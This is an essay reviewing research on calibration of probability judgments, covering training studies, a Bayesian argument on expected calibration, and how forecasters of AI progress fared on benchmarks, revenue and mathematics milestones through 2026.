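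Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also tested whether the skill carried over to other tasks. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants had used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before the training. The researchers could not explain why these people needed no training, or why the training worked for some tasks and not others.

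The comparison with the probability experts gives some idea of how long the effects of training lasted. Most of the trained people took that test three to six months after their last session, and the rest about a year after. Their calibration error was less than half that of the untrained group, but they were no more sensitive to difficulty. They had also scored 67% in their last round of training, almost the same as on the later test. They may have learned only a level of confidence that suited questions of that difficulty.

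Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff drew a similar conclusion in *Reasons for Confidence* (1980) from how quickly the gain appeared. If one round of feedback is enough, people are probably just adjusting the numbers they report. Koriat and colleagues had set out to change how people weigh the evidence, and this adjustment would not do that.

In their first experiment, people answered ten questions in the usual way. For ten more, they first listed every reason they could think of for and against each answer and rated each reason's strength. Their calibration improved markedly. Most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they gave a 90% or 100% chance of being correct.

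A second experiment, with 200 new people, tested which reasons mattered. Everyone first answered 30 questions normally. For the next 30, after choosing each answer, one group wrote a reason for it, another wrote a reason against it, and a third wrote one of each.

Writing a supporting reason had no effect, perhaps because people do that anyway. Writing a contradicting reason significantly improved calibration, though less than the full lists had in the first experiment. Writing one of each helped slightly, but not significantly. Koriat and colleagues noticed that in this group, the reason against an answer often merely qualified the reason for it.

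People found it hard to argue against themselves. The researchers excluded 11 people who were asked for contradicting reasons but wrote only or mostly supporting ones. Including them did not change the conclusion.

The result supports the idea that people neglect evidence against their own answers, an idea Juslin and colleagues later questioned. But the support is weaker than it looks because the questions were hard. They came from an earlier general knowledge test, and people had got only about 64% of them right on average. Almost anything that makes people less confident will improve their calibration on questions that hard. The experiment did not show whether the same exercise would make people too cautious on easy questions.

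Calibration and subject knowledge also improve with different kinds of teaching. Stone and Opel (2000) trained people to judge slides of works of art. Feedback on their own performance made them less overconfident. Feedback about the subject made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but also more overconfident. A course that only teaches people about their field could therefore make their calibration worse.

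The forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored in the 2010s tested training over a longer period and on real events. Volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of questions about world politics. *Developing expert political judgment*, an analysis of four years of these tournaments, criticises earlier training studies for using students who had little reason to care about the task, and single sessions that could not show whether the gains lasted.

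In the tournaments, the training took less than an hour and taught people, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened before. Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained ones. This is stronger evidence of a useful skill than any of the laboratory studies provide, because the questions were varied and the effect appeared in each year. But the Brier score combines calibration with resolution, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from better calibration.

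Friedman found that much shorter training, lasting two minutes, significantly improved the national security officials' judgments. People can learn to be less sure in that time, but they can hardly learn to weigh evidence better.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) reports an experiment that shows this kind of adjustment. In it, 300 novices judged the probability that a white blood cell in an image was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 images and saw the correct answer after each one, then judged 100 more and saw an AI model's prediction after each. Finally, they took a test without feedback or AI.

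The model was right about 94% of the time, and three groups saw its predictions in different forms. One group saw the original probabilities, which were not extreme enough for such an accurate model because it had learned from human judgments. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and mostly below 10% or above 90%. The third saw only the model's classification of each cell.

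Only the people who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' error hardly changed. The novices classified only about 70% of the cells correctly at first, so they had little reason to copy the near certainty of a model that was right 94% of the time.

All three groups became slightly more accurate, by about 3 points, and the group with the cautious model gained no more than the others. They had learned to be less certain in general, but not which cells they could be more certain about. The test came in the same session as the training, so nobody knows how long the effect would last.

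Showing participants a hundred correct answers at the start also seems to have done little for their calibration, since two of the three groups were about as badly calibrated at the end of the experiment as they had been during that stage. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites earlier research that likewise found that outcome feedback alone failed to improve calibration. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave their participants more useful feedback, a summary of each person's calibration over 200 answers.

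### Should a rational person expect to be calibrated?

In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) questioned the assumption behind all of this training, that poor calibration is a fault in the person. They asked when a coherent person would expect to be well calibrated. A person is coherent if their probabilities obey the laws of probability and change with new evidence as those laws require.

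A coherent forecaster who learns the outcome of each event before judging the next always expects to be well calibrated. Philip Dawid also reached this conclusion in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). Kadane and Lichtenstein showed that without such feedback, a coherent forecaster who thinks the order of the events makes no difference expects to be well calibrated only if she regards the events as independent. Independence here means that learning the outcome of one event would not change her probabilities for the others.

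An example shows why. Suppose a person uses the same clue to answer 100 questions. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the questions are fair, in which case the clue will be right 90% of the time, and a 50% chance that they are tricky, in which case it will be right only 50% of the time. Her probability for each answer should be

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

So she says 70% every time, but she expects to get either about 90 or about 50 right, and hardly ever 70. She knows in advance that she will probably look badly calibrated, but not whether she will look overconfident or underconfident.

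Feedback would solve her problem. If she learned that 18 of her first 20 answers were right, the odds that the questions were fair would be more than 1,500 to 1, and she should raise her confidence to almost 90%.

The argument explains how a rational person can be poorly calibrated on a single test. It less easily explains why people are overconfident on so many, because a person like the one in the example should be underconfident just as often. Kadane and Lichtenstein suspected that the findings of widespread overconfidence were still valid, but they doubted the research's practical value and concluded that efforts to train people in calibration "may be misplaced".

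One alternative to training is to correct the probabilities afterwards. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* suggests that if it rains on only 20% of the days for which a forecaster says 30%, people who use her forecasts might do best to read 30% as 20%. This requires a long record of similar forecasts, which weather forecasters have but an official judging a new kind of crisis usually lacks.

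## How well calibrated are experts who forecast AI?

People who forecast AI seldom have a record long enough to correct their probabilities in this way. They make few forecasts, the outcomes come late, and the technology may have changed by then. Writers on AI first cited calibration research as a reason to distrust confident predictions. By 2026, enough forecasts had come due that some could be tested directly.

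### How the research entered the debate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, drew on calibration research in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), a book chapter about catastrophes in general. He retold Alpert and Raiffa's experiment and concluded from the 1982 review that people are overconfident. To show that experts are overconfident too, he cited a 1976 study in which seven leading engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. Yudkowsky also warned readers against using their knowledge of biases only to attack arguments they disliked.

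In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used the psychologist James Shanteau's list of conditions under which experts judge well, such as quick feedback and many similar problems. They argued that people who predict when human-level AI will arrive work under few of these conditions. They then examined 95 such predictions. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked much like non-experts' predictions. In both groups, the most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Such predictions usually give a date without a probability, so nobody can measure their calibration.

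### From quizzes to forecasts

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that results from quizzes carry over to forecasts. They may not, because a person answering a quiz question is trying to remember or work out an existing answer, while nobody yet knows the answer to a forecasting question. A quiz writer can also favour surprising facts, but someone who writes questions about next year cannot know which outcomes will be surprising. If questions with surprising answers caused much of the overconfidence in quizzes, forecasts should show less of it.

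Fischhoff and Beyth's Israeli students, who gave fairly accurate probabilities for events on President Nixon's trips, fit this argument. But the events all concerned two trips, and many depended on how the same few meetings went. In 1982 Fischhoff and Donald MacGregor found that people's confidence in forecasts produced calibration curves strikingly similar to those from general knowledge tests. George Wright and Peter Ayton challenged that conclusion in 1986.

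NATO officials and economic forecasters are also overconfident, so the problem is probably not limited to quizzes. But weather forecasters avoid it, so we need AI forecasters' own forecasts, not just the general research, to determine how well calibrated they are and whether they expect too much progress or too little.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest early record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 people answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some participants were experts on particular threats, and others were superforecasters, chosen for their excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives results for the first 38 questions with known answers. Four of these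 questions concerned AI achievements that forecasters had thought unlikely.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

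The figures for the three benchmarks are presumably the chance of a score at least as high as the one achieved, since nobody would give much probability to one exact score.

Both groups expected too little AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. They gave the four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the domain experts. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. This may be because experts tend to have more faith in the technology they study,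 which would make their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast and less accurate when it is slow.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to questions about unlikely events that did not happen and figures that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably but still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

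### Four misses or one?

Four unlikely things happening together looks like strong evidence of bad calibration. How strong it is depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, someone who held the superforecasters' probabilities should have given all four together a chance of

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about 0.003%, roughly 1 in 32,000. With the experts' probabilities, the chance is about 0.2%, or 1 in 500.

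However, the outcomes were clearly not independent, because the same general improvement in AI models raises scores in mathematics, exam subjects and reading. The chance of all four happening can be no higher than the chance of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. It would equal that limit if the other three always happened whenever the least likely one did.

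The true figures lie somewhere between these extremes. A standard formula gives a sense of how much information is lost. If n outcomes all have the same correlation ρ with each other, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With four outcomes and a correlation of 0.8, that is 4 / 3.4, or about 1.2. The correlation here is only an illustration, but the four misses probably count as little more than one observation. Forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, and that one mistake affected every answer that depended on it.

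These four AI outcomes were also selected because they occurred after forecasters had thought them unlikely. A fair test of calibration would include the unlikely outcomes that did not occur. The superforecasters still did badly here, because even under the most generous assumption about correlation, their forecasts implied only about a 1 in 43 chance of what happened.

### Forecasts since 2024

People who forecast one year ahead did better. In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results.

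| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning tasks (1 = level of human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
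| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was close on two of the benchmarks, a little off on two and 20 points too low on Cybench. Forecasters did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. OpenAI raised its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which forecasters had given only a 30% chance.

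These forecasters were an unusual group. Most had followed the AI Digest's newsletter or posts, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. This probably made their forecasts more accurate, since they were more willing than most people to expect fast progress. Within the group, however, those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

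A less carefully selected group did worse over a longer period. Since 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has regularly collected forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared these and other predictions with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd estimated that a reader could have forecast well by assuming that whatever company leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

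Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. The AI Digest's respondents had already correctly predicted 40% for the end of 2025. By September 2026 the score was 94%.

Todd attributes his early errors partly to uncertainty about a single trend. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether that would last. He often predicted a rate halfway between the faster and slower ones, but the faster one continued. If others did the same, many of the panel's misses also have a common cause, and counting them separately exaggerates the evidence against the forecasters. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

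AI was still advancing faster than forecasters expected in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11. Respondents forecast the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert, that AI could complete 80% of the time. The best model at the time could complete 1.5-hour tasks, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes.

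Superforecasters were no longer the most cautious group, at least about eight-hour tasks. Their median date was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* in February 2026 that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With more data in July, they raised the figure to about 75%. Progress on software repairs was slower than they had predicted, while OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster.

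*AI 2027* was therefore too fast, but that doesn't show that its authors were badly calibrated. According to Todd, the scenario described the single course of events they considered most likely. Their median dates were later, because they saw more ways for progress to be delayed than to be even faster.

### The mathematics nobody expected

The largest forecasting error concerned mathematics research. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an important unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to Todd, their median date was about 2054. He himself put the chance of it happening by December 2027 at 7%.

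In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. He said he found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent programs had checked it.

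The median date was off by 28 years, but a date alone does not tell us how surprised the researchers should have been. Suppose one of them thought a solution equally likely in every year that remained without one, with a 50% chance by 2054. The chance of a solution within the first two years would then be

1 − 0.5^(2/30) ≈ 4.5%

That is close to Todd's figure for a slightly longer period. Even for a well-calibrated person, some events given a 5% chance will happen. These results also came from the rapid improvement in mathematical ability that had already upset forecasts about the Olympiad and FrontierMath, so they are further evidence of the same mistake.

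### Too slow or too sure?

Most of these comparisons show that forecasters expected slower progress than occurred, which doesn't establish that they were overconfident. Two people might both predict a score of 40% on a benchmark, one with a 90% range of 35% to 45% and the other with a 90% range of 10% to 85%. If the result is 75%, both underestimated progress equally, but only the first was too sure of her estimate. Researchers need forecasters' ranges or probabilities to tell these cases apart, and median forecasts don't include them.

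Some evidence does point to excessive certainty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, and the true scores fell in the far upper tail of their predicted distributions. They had considered such scores possible but very unlikely, as the superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament.

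Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published a more favourable result from an earlier tournament on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. For each question, the analysis calculated what share of the combined forecast's probability lay below the true value. If forecasts are well calibrated, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about a tenth of them fall between 0 and 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. The shares showed no statistically significant departure from an even spread.

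Separating the questions by subject showed that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a forecaster can look well calibrated overall while making predictable errors on each subject. Someone interested only in AI's abilities would have done better to adjust the forecasts upwards.

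Todd counts three of his own five forecasts on the panel as falling within his ranges, though some concern the end of 2026, and says the two misses were much too slow. If these were 80% ranges and the questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated person would still get three or fewer out of five about a quarter of the time. His record is therefore clearer evidence that he forecast too slow a pace than that his ranges were too narrow.

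### Forecasts that cannot be repeated

The forecasts that matter most in the debate about AI are the hardest to check. Among 22 forecasters and specialists who met to work through their disagreements, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither number can be well or badly calibrated on its own.

Waiting for the outcome would not help much in deciding which group to believe. The sceptics gave a 99.88% chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe, and the worried group gave 80%. If that happens, someone who had thought the two groups equally credible should favour the sceptics by only about 5 to 4, the ratio of those probabilities. If a catastrophe happens, there may be no one left to assess the forecasts.

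Most political forecasts, like forecasts about AI, concern events that happen only once, but forecasters' records can still be tracked. Nixon could make his first visit to China only once, yet Fischhoff and Beyth compared students' probabilities with outcomes across a set of events. *Improving judgments of existential risk* argues that debates about long-term risks stall because people have no reliable way to weigh rival claims, and proposes new tournaments to keep forecasters accountable for their short-term accuracy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets.

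Such records would help only if forecasters who are accurate on short-term questions also tend to be accurate on long-term ones. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on any of the long-term risks, so their short-run records are no reason to favor either the more worried or the less worried forecasters.

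That result is weaker than it sounds. Only 38 questions had known answers, and many were about subjects other than AI. The main groups of participants were also nearly equal in accuracy, so any link between accuracy and beliefs would be hard to detect. Nobody yet knows who is right about the long term, so the test compares people's accuracy on those questions with their long-term beliefs. Skill could still carry over to long-term forecasts among people who disagree for other reasons.

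Very small probabilities are also hard to check. Someone who correctly gives 1% to each of 300 independent events still has about a 5% chance of seeing none of them happen. It takes hundreds of outcomes to tell her apart from someone who should have said 0.1%, and AI questions are rarely independent. Kadane and Lichtenstein's argument about linked outcomes and missing feedback applies here too.

Short-term records are still worth keeping. They show that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, which they can correct for when estimating how soon a dangerous ability might appear. But benchmark forecasts hardly test anyone's judgment of how likely people are to lose control of such an ability, or to prevent harm from it.

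The next group of tournament questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to examine whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk.
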